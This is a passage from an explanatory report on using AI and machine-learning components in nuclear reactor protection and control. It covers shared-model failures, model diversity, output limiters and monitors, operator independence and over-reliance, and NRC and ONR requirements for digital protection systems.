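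The same thing can happen across a fleet of reactors that all use one model. Suppose 50 reactors each have a learned protection model, and any newly trained model has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious defect. If the 50 models are unrelated, the chance that ten or more reactors have a defect is less than one in a billion. If every reactor uses the same model, there is a 1 in 100 chance that all 50 have the defect. The average number of defective reactors is 0.5 in both cases, so analysing the safety of each reactor separately would show no difference.

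Whether those reactors would fail at the same time depends on what triggers the defect. Large pipe breaks are rare and local, so the first failure would probably give the other owners years of warning. A grid disturbance could reach many plants within seconds, and within days a heatwave could warm their cooling water beyond the range in the training data.

A shared defect would be expensive even if it never caused an accident. Oskarshamn 1 stood idle for months because its power supply resembled the one that had failed at Forsmark. If 50 reactors of 900 megawatts had to shut down for the same reason, the grid would lose 45,000 megawatts.

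There are still good reasons to use one model across the fleet. The fleet collects operating experience 50 times faster than a single reactor, and engineers have only one model to understand and correct. Installing updates in stages keeps some of this benefit and limits the damage a faulty update can do, but the first reactors to use a new protection model would provide little evidence about it. If five reactors use it for a year and each needs one automatic shutdown, the owner sees how the model responds to only five demands. A defect that appears once in 100 demands has only a 5 per cent chance of showing up in those five.

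Another precaution is to leave the old version in two of the four channels. Since any two channels can trip the reactor, the old pair could still act if the new pair missed a demand. This protects against a mistake that retraining introduced, but not against a gap in the original training data, which both versions share.

### Which differences reduce the overlap

The simplest way to get several models is to train one architecture repeatedly from different random starting points and average the results. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) describes this method, called a deep ensemble, as a way to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) found that deep ensembles were the best of the tested designs at flagging unfamiliar sensor data.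 But the models can also produce the same wrong answer, which makes the prediction look certain.

Random starts are also the weakest source of difference. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 image classifiers, mostly of similar accuracy. Changing the training settings made the models' errors differ more than changing the random start did. Changing the architecture had a larger effect, changing the training objective a larger one still, and changing the training data the largest. The pair that differed most had accuracies of 76.5 and 75.5 per cent, and together they reached 83.4 per cent. Models trained on different data also specialised, with one better on images of nature and another on images of man-made things.

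In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) used a driving simulator to compare different models with different camera positions. They counted how often at least one version neither missed an object nor reported something that was not there.

| Arrangement | At least one version correct | All versions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, one camera | 80.6% | 80.6% |
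| One model, five cameras | 90.3% | 68.7% |
| Five models, one camera | 95.6% | 62.8% |

Using different models helped more than using different cameras, but the five cameras were a weak test of sensor diversity. They were all the same type and were within 60 centimetres of the centre line, so they recorded much the same view. In a reactor, measurements of neutron flux and coolant pressure differ from each other far more than these views did.

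Even different models did not fail independently. For the first two that Nagao and Machida combined, at least one was wrong about 27.5 per cent of objects and both were wrong about 9.6 per cent. Those figures imply an average error rate of about 18.5 per cent for each model, so independent failures would have coincided on only about 3.4 per cent. Pairs from a single family of designs covered about 85 per cent of objects, while the best pair covered 93 per cent. That pair included the least accurate of the original five models, so a designer who picked the two most accurate would have missed it.

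A plant could shut down whenever any one of five models signals. This would catch the most real demands, but every model's false alarms would also stop the reactor, as the right-hand column of the table shows. A majority vote would cause fewer false trips but would miss any demand that defeats most of the models.

Designers can also choose models that measurably differ from one another. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared text from 38 language models and used the comparison to pick groups of five that seemed to work differently. Under majority voting, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar accuracy. This is a real improvement, but far smaller than the hundredfold or thousandfold reduction in failures that designers would want from a second layer in a safety case.

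For a reactor, the best-supported step is therefore to train the models on different data, above all data from different sources. Two samples from one simulator would contain the same physical errors. Measurements from a real plant, like those in the neutron-detector study, avoid those errors for ordinary operation but include hardly any accidents. A second simulator helps if its developers made different assumptions, though both simulators may rest on the same laboratory experiments. Using different sensors for each layer guards against a bad reading, but not against a simulator that calculates both the neutron flux and the pressure from the same faulty equations.

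Physics-based methods can be independent of a network's training data, but only if they are separate from the code that produced it. Jeong and colleagues devised a rule that accepts the network's prediction only when it stays close to the training data and otherwise calls for a full run of MAAP, the code that produced that data. On the half of the test accidents reserved for checking the rule, it accepted about 37 per cent, and none of those was a failure by their main measure. However, about 9 per cent of the accepted predictions broke a limit they had set for core temperature errors. A MAAP run can correct the network's departures from the code but not the code's own mistakes.

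A simpler check can be more independent. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest that using the simplest possible technology alongside AI may be effective at stopping unknown failures from causing harm. In the pressuriser example, a short calculation could compare the coolant's temperature with its boiling point at the measured pressure. Whatever the pressuriser level, it would show that the coolant was boiling and the emergency flow should continue. The boiling point of water comes from laboratory measurements, not from the plant simulator. The calculation would still need working temperature and pressure sensors, and if the controller and the monitor used the same ones, a sensor fault could cause errors in all three.

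## How can a plant use an AI component without depending on it for protection?

A plant can use an AI component safely if the plant stays safe when the component is wrong. This is easiest when the AI adjusts normal operation within limits that other equipment enforces, and a separate protection system without AI can still shut the reactor down. The arrangement no longer works if the two systems share a model, training data or a sensor, because the same error can then cause a disturbance and stop the protection system from responding to it.

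The safety case has to rely mostly on the surrounding equipment, because the AI component cannot yet support most of it. CNSC, ONR and NRC state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. In its advice to ONR, Adelard considers it infeasible at present for such a component to be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest uses.

### Three claims for a safety case

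Adelard sets out three claims that an operator could make about an AI component. The same system may need different claims for different hazards.

| Claim | What the operator has to show | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plant can tolerate the AI's failure | Every output the AI can produce is safe | AI adjusts a flow within a range already proven safe |
| Other components prevent the harm | They detect the problem, act in time and bring the plant to a safe state | A conventional trip stops the reactor when an AI controller lets the pressure rise too far |
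| The AI removes greater risks than it adds | The benefit outweighs the new risk, and what remains is tolerable and ALARP | A robot does work that exposes people to radiation |

The claim that the plant can tolerate failure doesn't depend on whether the AI is right, because the plant stays safe whatever the AI does. But supporting that claim requires a complete list of possible outputs, which is realistic only when the outputs are simple. If an AI component sets ten valves to any of ten positions each, there are ten billion combinations, and some may be dangerous even if each valve's position is safe on its own. Timing also matters, because a valve that keeps opening and closing may cause trouble at settings that would be harmless if it stayed still. Adelard warns that sensor noise can make an AI component's output swing back and forth even when the plant is steady.

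Showing that every output is safe is not enough to justify using AI. Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as safe. To meet the ALARP test, the operator also has to show that the AI is preferable to conventional equipment.

A plant can rely on other components to prevent harm from an AI failure only if it has a safe state to go to. If an AI component that fine-tunes reactor power misbehaves, the plant can switch it off and let a conventional controller take over. Switching off an AI component that controls emergency cooling is dangerous unless something else keeps the water flowing. Adelard expects that many AI components will do jobs no conventional system can do, so a person would have to take over if they failed. This fallback works only if people can take over reliably.

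As an example of AI removing greater risks, the three regulators describe a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. If an AI system did the work, the risk of it damaging the cabinet might be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose. The regulators also advise designers to plan for recovery from failures. If the machine reduced the staff's dose by 10 millisieverts a year, but each breakdown exposed them to 2 millisieverts during repairs, five breakdowns a year would cancel the benefit. With more than five, the staff would receive a higher dose than they would without the machine.

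This comparison is hard to make for a reactor, because nobody can reliably estimate how often the AI will fail. It is most convincing when the benefit is large and even the worst failure would do little harm.

### Limits on the AI's output

The simplest protection is a conventional limiter between the AI component and the equipment it controls. Suppose a conventional controller calculates how much feedwater a steam generator needs, and an AI component may adjust the result by up to 3 per cent. If the AI component outputs a 40 per cent reduction, the limiter passes on only 3 per cent.

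Even this small reduction would eventually empty the steam generator if nothing corrected it, so the conventional controller has to keep measuring the water level and raising its own figure as the level falls. Engineers have to prove that the plant is safe at both ends of the permitted range for as long as the AI component might stay there, not only at the moment it makes the change.

Limiting how fast an AI component can change a reactor's power can give other systems time to act. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated reactor in which an AI component chooses the target power and a conventional controller moves the control rods. The rods can move no faster than about 0.3 millimetres a second, which changes the power by about 5 per cent of full power each minute. If the AI component wrongly raised the target from half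 power to full power, the change would take about ten minutes.

The limiter must not get its information from the AI component. If a learned model estimates the coolant temperature and the limiter uses that estimate to determine what is safe, an estimate 20 degrees too low shifts the limit by 20 degrees.

Physical limits work without software, so they hold regardless of what the AI component calculates. A mechanical stop can prevent a valve from opening beyond a certain flow, and an interlock can prevent two valves from opening together. But a mechanical stop also restricts operators, so it is a poor choice if they might need the full flow in an emergency.

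### A separate protection system

Output limits reduce the number of dangerous disturbances, but they may be set wrongly or fail, so the plant still needs a protection system with its own measurements. To keep that system independent, designers must ensure that the AI component cannot block or delay a trip or change the trip limits. CNSC, ONR and NRC expect plants that use AI to follow the usual principle of not relying exclusively on any one layer of defence, however robust.

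With such a system in place, a good AI controller can make the plant safer even though nobody depends on it for protection. Suppose the plant has one demand a year and a conventional protection system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴, so the system fails to shut the plant down 10⁻⁴ times a year on average. Now suppose an AI controller smooths out enough disturbances to cut demands to 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

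| Arrangement | Demands a year | pfd on those demands | Missed shutdowns a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI controller | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| AI controller, independent protection | 0.2 | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| AI controller prevents only the easy demands | 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| AI controller and protection share a model | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻² |

With independent protection, missed shutdowns become five times rarer. In the last row, the protection system uses the same learned model as the controller, and it fails in a tenth of the remaining demands because of the model's error. The plant then misses a shutdown about once in 50 years, 200 times more often than without AI. Operators would see everyday running improve greatly, with demands five times rarer, and might not discover the weakness for decades.

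The break-even point is much lower than a tenth. Because the AI controller has cut demands to a fifth of their previous number, the plant is safer overall only if the pfd on the remaining demands stays below 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times its old value. A shared error that defeats the protection system in 4 of every 10,000 remaining demands would cancel the benefit. The experiments on models that fail together give no reason to assume that a shared model would cause such failures less often than that.

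The case in the third row can arise without a shared model. Suppose four fifths of the original demands are easy and the protection system never fails on them, but it fails on 5 in 10,000 of the rest. Its overall pfd is still 10⁻⁴. If the AI controller prevents only easy demands, it prevents none of the missed shutdowns. Engineers therefore need to know which demands the AI controller prevents, as well as how many.

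Rarer demands also provide less evidence about the protection system. In forty years, there would be about 8 real demands instead of 40. By the testing formula, 8 successes show with 95 per cent confidence only that the pfd is no higher than about 0.3, compared with 0.07 for 40 successes. The operator would therefore have to rely more on simulated tests.

An AI component can also increase the number of demands. For example, the three regulators' model recommends less turbine maintenance, which causes more reactor trips. If demands rise from one to three a year and the independent pfd stays at 10⁻⁴, the frequency of missed shutdowns rises from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

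The regulators include this example in their discussion of AI whose failure would have little or no direct effect on safety. The model has no connection to the protection system and could pass every test of independence. An analyst would find the problem only by tracing how poor maintenance affects the reactor. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) extends the same concern to any AI system outside the safety functions that fails often or raises many false alarms, because it can strain other equipment and the operators.

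### Checking an action before the plant carries it out

A fixed limit is the same in every situation, but a change in flow that is safe at half power may be unsafe at full power. The plant can instead simulate each action the AI component proposes and allow it only if the simulated result stays within the plant's limits. Adelard suggests this for tasks where good answers are hard to find but easy to check. The plant can then tolerate frequent errors by the AI component, as long as the check catches them.

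In *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) tested such a check on a simulated pressurised water reactor that adjusts its power to follow grid demand. These adjustments can push too much of the power into the top or bottom half of the core. The plant corrects this by adding water or boron, which absorbs neutrons. A conventional optimiser can calculate how much to add, but it may take up to a minute each time, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it.

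At each one-minute step, the check worked as follows:

1. The network proposed additions of water or boron for the next 30 minutes.
2. A simulation predicted how the core would respond.
3. If the power balance stayed within 5 percentage points of its target throughout, the plant followed the proposal.
4. Otherwise, the optimiser calculated a new one.

In 500 simulated 48-hour runs, several versions of the network working alone kept the balance within the limit throughout 94 to 97 per cent of runs. The check raised this to between 99.8 and 99.9 per cent while rejecting only about 1.6 per cent of the proposals. It made a much larger difference when the grid's demand suddenly changed direction, which had never happened in training. The networks succeeded in only 10 to 26 per cent of those runs alone, but in about 98.6 per cent with the check. The optimiser itself could stay within the limit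 in all of these runs.

The check missed some unsafe proposals, because a proposal can look safe for the next half hour and still lead to a state from which no later action keeps the reactor within its limit. Beja-Battais and colleagues also note that the check relies on an accurate simulation. They used one simplified reactor model, so their results do not show what would happen if the predictions were wrong.

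Lim and colleagues ran into this problem. Their AI component set power targets for a simulated reactor cooled by molten salt, and a program called a reference governor lowered any target that it predicted would break a limit on flow or temperature. To run quickly, the governor used a simplified model trained on results from a more detailed simulator. In one demonstration, it correctly predicted that a requested change in power would push a temperature above its limit of 890 kelvin (617°C), and it reduced the target. But the simplified model slightly underestimated the temperature, which still crossed the limit when the researchers ran the reduced target in the detailed simulator.

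Engineers can allow for such errors with a margin. If the predictions are never more than 10 degrees too low, the governor could use a limit of 880 kelvin instead of 890. But engineers would have to estimate the largest error from conditions they had already simulated or measured, and the error might be larger in other conditions. The check also takes time, so it suits slow adjustments of power better than a trip that has to happen within seconds. The plant should still have a separate protection system behind it.

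### What monitors can miss

Adelard distinguishes three types of monitor by what they watch.

| Monitor | What it watches | Failure it can catch | Failure it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | The inputs and surroundings | A sensor reading outside the tested range | Normal readings in an unfamiliar combination |
| Health | The AI component's internal state | An answer the model itself marks as uncertain | A wrong answer given with high confidence |
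| Behaviour | The outputs | A flow command far above the permitted maximum | A wrong command within the permitted range |

#### Environment monitors

An environment monitor checks that the AI component is still within its operating domain. Checking each reading separately is easy but may not be enough. At Three Mile Island, the pressuriser level was high while the coolant system pressure was low. Each reading could be within its tested range, and so pass the check, even if the training data never contained the two together.

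Checking combinations of readings is much harder. If twenty sensor readings are each divided into ten bands, there are 10²⁰ combinations, too many for engineers to approve one by one. They can train a detector to recognise unfamiliar combinations, but the detector learns what is familiar from the same kind of data as the AI component, and often from the same data. Adelard concludes that it is hard to prove that such detectors work, for many of the same reasons as for the AI component, and that operators should not rely heavily on them at present.

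A detector that works from the AI component's own internal values can also miss an unfamiliar accident. Suppose a model learns to distinguish different pipe breaks by pressure and flow, and ignores a radiation reading that never helped during training. An unfamiliar accident that first shows up as radiation will produce the same internal values as a healthy plant, so the detector will not flag it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors have errors of this kind that cannot be removed, because they test whether an input produces unusual internal values or an unconfident answer rather than whether the input is unfamiliar.

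*AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a new detector, acknowledges that good results on particular data sets may not mean that a detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs in general, because a large share of plausible unfamiliar inputs remains untested.

#### Health monitors

Many AI models can output a confidence figure with each answer. Some are trained to produce this figure, while others derive it from the strength of the output or from how much the answer changes when the input changes slightly. In almost every case, the figure comes from the AI component or depends on its outputs, so the same error can affect both the answer and the figure. Adelard advises against treating the figure as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. For example, a confidence figure of 99.9 per cent does not mean that the pfd is 10⁻³.

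#### Behaviour monitors

A behaviour monitor can be independent of the training data, because engineers can take its limits from the plant's safety analysis. However, it can't catch a wrong command that falls within those limits. If the permitted flow is from 80 to 120 per cent of normal, the monitor will stop a command for 150 per cent, but not one for 80 per cent when the plant needs 110.

Adelard rates the risk of using AI in functions with a significant effect on safety as medium when conventional monitors can detect the AI's failures and high when they cannot. Where conventional equipment cannot check the AI's output, a simpler model whose steps a person can follow, such as a decision tree, could veto it. But if both models were trained on the same simulator, they may still give the same wrong answer.

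#### The cost of false alarms

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes judging a monitor by how much safety it adds, how much hazard remains and how much it reduces availability. Suppose an AI component issues 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous, and a monitor blocks 90 of the dangerous commands and 5 per cent of the safe ones. The monitor removes nine tenths of the hazard, but it lets through 10 dangerous commands and blocks 495 safe ones.

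In a reactor, those false alarms can reduce safety as well as output. In the earlier example, the AI controller cut demands on the protection system to 0.2 a year. If false alarms from its monitor disturbed the plant enough to cause two more demands a year, the total would be 2.2. Even with independent protection, missed shutdowns would be more than twice as frequent as without AI.

### The safe region, the effective region and the operational envelope

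A monitor needs to know when to intervene. Adelard defines three sets of operating conditions for this purpose:

- The safe region contains the conditions in which the system remains safe. Engineers find it from the safety requirements and the analysis of possible hazards.
- The effective region contains the conditions in which the supplier's specifications and tests show that the AI component works well.
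- The operational envelope contains the conditions expected in normal use. It should lie entirely inside both regions.

In a simplified example, the safe region for the water level in a steam generator runs from 25 to 85 per cent, the effective region from 35 to 75 per cent, and the operational envelope from 45 to 65 per cent. At 70 per cent, the level has left the envelope, but the AI component may be able to bring it back without help. At 76 per cent, the plant is still safe, but nobody has shown that the AI component works there, so the monitor switches to a conventional controller. If the level reaches 85 per cent, the protection system trips the reactor.

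The gap between 75 and 85 per cent gives the conventional controller time to act. If the level were rising by 1 percentage point a second and switching took four seconds, the level would reach 79 per cent before the conventional controller took over. With a gap of only 3 points, the reactor would trip before the switch was complete.

Real boundaries are harder to draw because the safe water level may depend on power, pressure and how fast both are changing, so a single pair of numbers cannot define it. The effective region can also contain gaps between the inputs that engineers tested, so Adelard warns that good performance is not guaranteed even inside it. Good performance also does not make a condition safe. A supplier might train a controller successfully in simulations above the plant's permitted power, but the plant still must not operate at that power.

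### Do tight limits remove the benefit?

One objection to all these designs is that the safest limits leave the AI component with nothing useful to do. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which a monitor raises a warning on every input, so the neural network is safe but performs badly. Adelard accepts that there is a trade-off. An operator could restrict an AI component to inputs that engineers have already tested it on, but it would then lose much of its ability to handle new situations, which is one of the main reasons for using AI.

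The loss is smaller when the task is to find the best setting within a range that is already safe. Adelard gives the example of reducing temperature swings while a plant changes power. Some safe settings cause less wear than others, and an AI component trained on operating data may find better ones than a fixed rule would.

The load-following experiment supports this reply. With the check, the controller ran about seven times faster than the optimiser alone, compared with about fifteen times faster for the network without a check. It also balanced the core's power slightly better than the unchecked network, because the optimiser replaced some of the network's worst proposals. This arrangement worked because the network was usually right in familiar conditions and the slower optimiser was available when it was wrong.

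Limiting an AI component's outputs works less well in the protection system. A flow controller has a range of safe outputs, but a trip channel either signals a shutdown or doesn't, and no limit on its output can make it safe to miss a shutdown the reactor needs. An AI component could still serve as an extra trip channel that can start a shutdown but never prevent one. Adelard's route map includes an AI trip function of this kind, with a conventional system or an operator as its backup. Such a channel might recognise some accidents earlier than fixed limits would, but each false alarm would shut down the reactor and leave the plant dependent on its cooling systems to remove decay heat.

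## Can human operators count as an independent layer?

Operators can count as an independent layer when they have time to act and their instruments and controls do not depend on the system that failed. They can have enough time if a fault takes hours to become dangerous, but not if it takes seconds. AI makes the operators' independence harder to achieve, because the same model can act on the plant, supply the display and advise the crew.

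### What an operator needs

If a shared defect could disable a US plant's digital protection system, the owner can deal with it in several ways. One is to provide a diverse backup. Under the NRC's review guidance, that backup can be a manual action, which may perform the lost function or a different one that makes up for it. The operator needs five things:

- **Separate information.** At Three Mile Island the instruments showed a stuck-open valve as closed, and the crew acted on what they saw.
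- **Enough time** to notice the problem, work out the cause and act.
- **A written procedure** that covers the situation.
- **Training and practice** in that action.
- **Controls that bypass the failed equipment.** The manual switch at Salem worked because it energised a coil that the automatic signal did not use.

The NRC expects the manual controls to connect downstream of anything the shared defect could affect, because a button that sends its signal through the failed computer would not work. If the action takes place outside the control room, the operator must also be able to reach the equipment in the conditions the accident creates.

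A partial failure can be harder to handle than a complete one. The NRC warns that if half of an emergency cooling system starts and the display wrongly shows that all of it has started, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if nothing had started.

### Time available and time required

Human-factors guidance from the NRC (2016) compares the time available for operators to act with the time required. The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant behaves after the fault. The time required comes from breaking the operators' task into steps, including diagnosis, communication and walking, and estimating how long each one takes.

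Suppose a plant has 55 minutes before it needs a backup pump. The crew needs 1 minute to acknowledge the alarm, 10 to diagnose the fault, 4 to find the procedure, 10 to reach the pump and 5 to start it and check the flow. The time required is 30 minutes, which leaves 25 minutes to spare.

Those 25 minutes have to cover operator mistakes and errors in the time estimates. One method the NRC accepts is to set aside enough time to recover from the worst single error operators could plausibly make. If going to the wrong pump room would add 12 minutes, the total is 42 minutes and the action still fits within the time available. Because the gap between the two times is under 30 minutes, reviewers would look more closely, and the owner should check the estimate by at least two methods.

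The owner then has to test the action on a full simulator of the control room, with every crew and no more than the plant's minimum staff. The average crew must finish within the estimated 30 minutes, and each crew's time plus the 12-minute allowance must be less than 55 minutes. A crew that took 44 minutes would therefore fail the test even if the average were 29. For failures of a digital protection system, the tests should include failed displays and several ways the system could go wrong. If no manual arrangement passes, the NRC advises the owner to consider automating the action.

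Operators can have very little time to spare. In the Turkey Point simulator trials, the slowest crew finished only about 45 seconds before the time limit calculated by the plant's owner, and pressing one wrong button could have used up those seconds.

### The 30-minute rule

Other regulators generally expect a reactor to protect itself without human help for at least about half an hour in accidents that its designers planned for.

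| Source | Time before the plant may depend on an operator | When the clock starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ONR guide, 2024 | About 30 minutes | When the plant tells the operator that a safety system is needed |
| ONR draft principles, 2026 | About 30 minutes, unless justified | At the fault |
| Western European regulators' association (WENRA) | 30 minutes, unless justified | At the event that starts the accident |
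| IAEA | For example, 30 minutes in the control room or 60 elsewhere on the plant | Set for each design |

All but the draft appear in ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), which also explains the reasoning. The 30-minute figure is meant to make designers provide automatic systems large enough to manage alone at first, because people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they face many alarms they do not yet understand. It is not based on measurements of how long operators need. The safety case normally has to assume 30 minutes even if analysis shows that a crew would be ready to act after 10, but it has to assume 40 if the crew would need 40.

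The starting point of the 30-minute period matters if the warning comes late. Suppose a faulty display hides a problem for 20 minutes. If the period starts when the problem begins, a plant that can protect itself for 30 minutes meets the rule, but its crew has only 10 minutes to think. If the period starts at the warning, the plant has to protect itself for 50 minutes.

Operators may still act sooner under the rule. ONR wants them to be able to start a safety system early or restore one that has failed, but not to switch off one that is responding correctly. An existing plant may rely on operators acting sooner if its owner shows that automating the action is not reasonably practicable. The rule does not apply to severe accidents, but ONR advises considerable caution about relying on early operator action in them, because operators have met such conditions only in exercises.

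ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who might be credited with responding to an alarm in less than 30 minutes. The driver is already controlling the load, there are few possible faults, and the right response is always to stop. If an AI component drove the crane and the driver only watched, the first reason would no longer apply.

### How AI weakens each condition

Independent information is the easiest condition to lose without anyone noticing. Suppose a learned model corrects faulty sensor readings and sends the results to both the protection system and the control-room display. If the model reports a coolant temperature 30 degrees too low, the protection system does not act and the operator sees a normal reading. A second screen fed by the same model would show the same wrong temperature. A plain gauge with its own sensor would reveal the error if the crew's procedure tells them to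 check it.

AI-written advice can cause the same problem even when the instruments are right. Adelard points out that a wrong but highly plausible output may show no sign of error. In the pressuriser example, a model trained on a faulty simulator could generate advice to reduce emergency cooling because the water level is high. The level would in fact be high, so checking it would make the advice more convincing.

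With conventional equipment, operators can often work out what has gone wrong. CNSC, ONR and NRC note that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits and readily see when one is malfunctioning. Operators can also compare an instrument with its neighbours. Most modern AI gives them little to compare, and Adelard considers that current systems cannot meaningfully explain why they produced a particular output. If diagnosis takes 25 minutes instead of 10 in the earlier example, the time required rises from 30 to 45 minutes. Adding the 12-minute allowance brings the total to 57 minutes, which exceeds the time available.

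AI can also reduce the time operators have to respond. CNSC, ONR and NRC expect this time to shrink as AI moves from making recommendations to running equipment. A good controller may also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an AI component might keep a slowly leaking tank full by gradually opening a supply valve. The level stays normal for 40 minutes, until the valve is fully open. An operator watching only the level then has 15 minutes to find the leak before the tank runs dry, instead of the 55 minutes available when the leak began. A conventional controller can hide a leak in the same way, so an alarm on the valve's position is useful with either.

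The last condition, practice, weakens over years. Adelard writes that operators responsible for an AI component's output need to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. If the AI component does that task every day, operators may do it only in training. The NRC already expects owners to monitor whether crews can still perform the manual actions the safety case relies on, though it doesn't expect them to repeat the full set of simulator tests. That monitoring would matter more in a plant where AI had taken over the routine work.

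### Approving each action and supervising

Adelard distinguishes an operator "in the loop", who approves all or the most important of the AI's decisions, from one "on the loop", who supervises while the AI acts. It considers the first arrangement the most realistic for nuclear uses. For the most critical uses, it suggests a stricter form in which the AI acts only when someone asks it to.

The two roles differ most when the operator does nothing. If an AI component proposes a change in feedwater flow and the operator has to approve it, a distracted operator leaves the flow as it was. If the operator only supervises, the change goes ahead. Approval is therefore safer for adjustments that the plant can do without. Supervision is safer for emergency actions, because waiting for a slow operator's approval would delay cooling that the reactor needs. A plant that required approval for every reactor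 trip would be less safe than one with no AI.

Approval also takes time. If an AI component makes one proposal a minute and a proper check takes three minutes, one operator can check only a third of the proposals. The rest must wait or go through unchecked, and an operator who approves proposals without reading them is in effect only supervising. Adelard therefore advises that approval may not suit rapid decisions, and that designers may need to reduce an AI system's autonomy until people can control it.

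Approving an AI's actions or supervising it does not by itself make an operator independent. An operator who approves every action after reading only the AI's explanation has no separate evidence that the action is right, but a supervisor with a separate gauge may have such evidence.

### Over-reliance

According to CNSC, ONR and NRC, operators may distrust an AI system and second-guess its correct decisions, or they may assume that it is always right and stop checking, so that they no longer act as its backup. The NRC raises a related concern that in highly automated plants of any kind, too little work can make operators inattentive.

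Psychologists have studied over-reliance on automation since the 1990s, mostly with students and pilots. In a typical experiment, participants do several tasks at once while an automatic system monitors a set of gauges for them, and the researchers make that system miss some faults. People tend to overlook more of these faults when the automation has been consistently reliable. A licensed crew, which works as a team and follows procedures, may do better or worse than a student alone at a screen. The three regulators present over-reliance as a concern but give no rate for a safety case to use.

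Operators find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. If an AI adviser makes 20 recommendations in a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, an operator will see a wrong one about every 50 shifts. In most shifts, checking finds no errors, so the operator comes to see it as unnecessary.

An owner could measure how often crews miss wrong AI advice by adding some to simulator sessions. But if crews caught all of 20 such errors, the owner could conclude from the testing formula, with 95 per cent confidence, only that they miss no more than about 14 per cent. Even that would be optimistic if crews were more suspicious in the simulator than at work, where months may pass without a fault.

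### A slow fault and a fast one

Suppose an AI component runs the cooling pumps for a pool of used fuel and wrongly reduces the flow. The water starts at 40°C and warms by 5 degrees an hour, so it would boil after 12 hours. A thermometer separate from the AI component sounds an alarm at 60°C, four hours after the fault began and eight hours before boiling. The crew takes 30 minutes to diagnose the fault, 15 to reach the pumps and 20 to start a spare one by hand. Even if a mistake adds another half hour, they finish more than six hours before the water would boil.

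In this case the operators are a strong layer, because they have time to call colleagues, question the AI's output and try a second method if the first fails. But they need a temperature reading that doesn't come from the AI component. If the only temperature on display is the component's own estimate, and it stays at 40°C, the operators may not learn of the problem until someone sees steam.

Suppose a fault pulls control rods out of a reactor at full power, and power rises by 10 percentage points a second. If the fuel would be damaged at 150 per cent, the crew has five seconds, and the rods need some of that time to drop. The Salem operators tripped their reactor within about three seconds, but they were already watching the water level fall, and a safety case cannot assume that a crew will be watching the right instrument. In a fault this fast, the operator cannot be the second layer, however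 good the displays and training. The plant needs another automatic system that does not share the first one's defect.

### When AI advice helps the crew

Operators make mistakes even when no AI is involved, as they did at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse. ONR considers automatic starting of safety systems normally more reliable than human action. Its draft principles would keep the rule that operators must not be able to override a correct safety action. This kind of automation prevents some errors, and good AI advice might prevent others by helping a crew find the right procedure.

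Whether such advice makes the plant safer depends on when the advice is wrong. Suppose a protection system has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, and its backup is a manual action that the crew fails to carry out one time in ten, as NRC analysts assumed for Salem. Now suppose the crew has an AI adviser that is right 99 per cent of the time, and that they fail in 2 per cent of cases when the advice is right and in 80 per cent when it is wrong.

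| Arrangement | Chance that the crew fails, given that the protection system has failed | Both fail, per demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI adviser | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Adviser's errors unrelated to the protection system's | 0.028 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Adviser always wrong when the protection system fails | 0.8 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The unrelated adviser makes a joint failure less than a third as likely. In the last row, a joint failure is eight times as likely as with no adviser, which could happen if the adviser and the protection system used the same learned model. In its draft, ONR asks analysts to consider this kind of dependence between people and systems so that they do not multiply unrealistically low human error figures.

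With these numbers, the adviser improves safety only if it is wrong in fewer than about a tenth of the cases where the protection system has failed. Its 99 per cent accuracy over all cases does not show that it meets this condition. The owner would have to test it on the demands that the protection system misses, which are rare and mostly unknown in advance.

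## What do nuclear regulators require of digital protection systems?

Regulators expect plant operators to plan for a software defect that disables every channel of a digital protection system, but they differ on when a second automatic system is required. The United States requires one for some failures, and since 2023 it has let operators go without one for other failures if they can show that the added risk is small. Britain leaves the design to operators but limits how reliable they may assume any one system to be.

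### Independence and separation in the US design criteria

US plants follow the General Design Criteria, which the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued in 1971. Branch Technical Position 7-19, the NRC's guide for reviewers of digital systems, cites four of them.

| Criterion | What the design must achieve |
| --- | --- |
| 22 | Natural hazards, maintenance, testing and accidents do not make the redundant channels lose the protection function. Designers use diversity "to the extent practical". |
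| 24 | Protection and control are separate enough that their connections do not significantly impair safety. |
| 25 | The fuel stays within its limits after any single malfunction of the equipment that controls the chain reaction, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. |
| 26 | The plant has two independent ways to control the chain reaction, based on different design principles. One uses control rods. |

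Criterion 24 allows control and protection to share a component, but the protection system must still meet all its requirements after that component fails. Suppose one of four pressure sensors also supplies the control system. The sensor fails, the control system reacts by raising power, and the protection system loses a channel just when it is needed. The other three channels must then withstand one further failure, which they can do under two-out-of-four voting.

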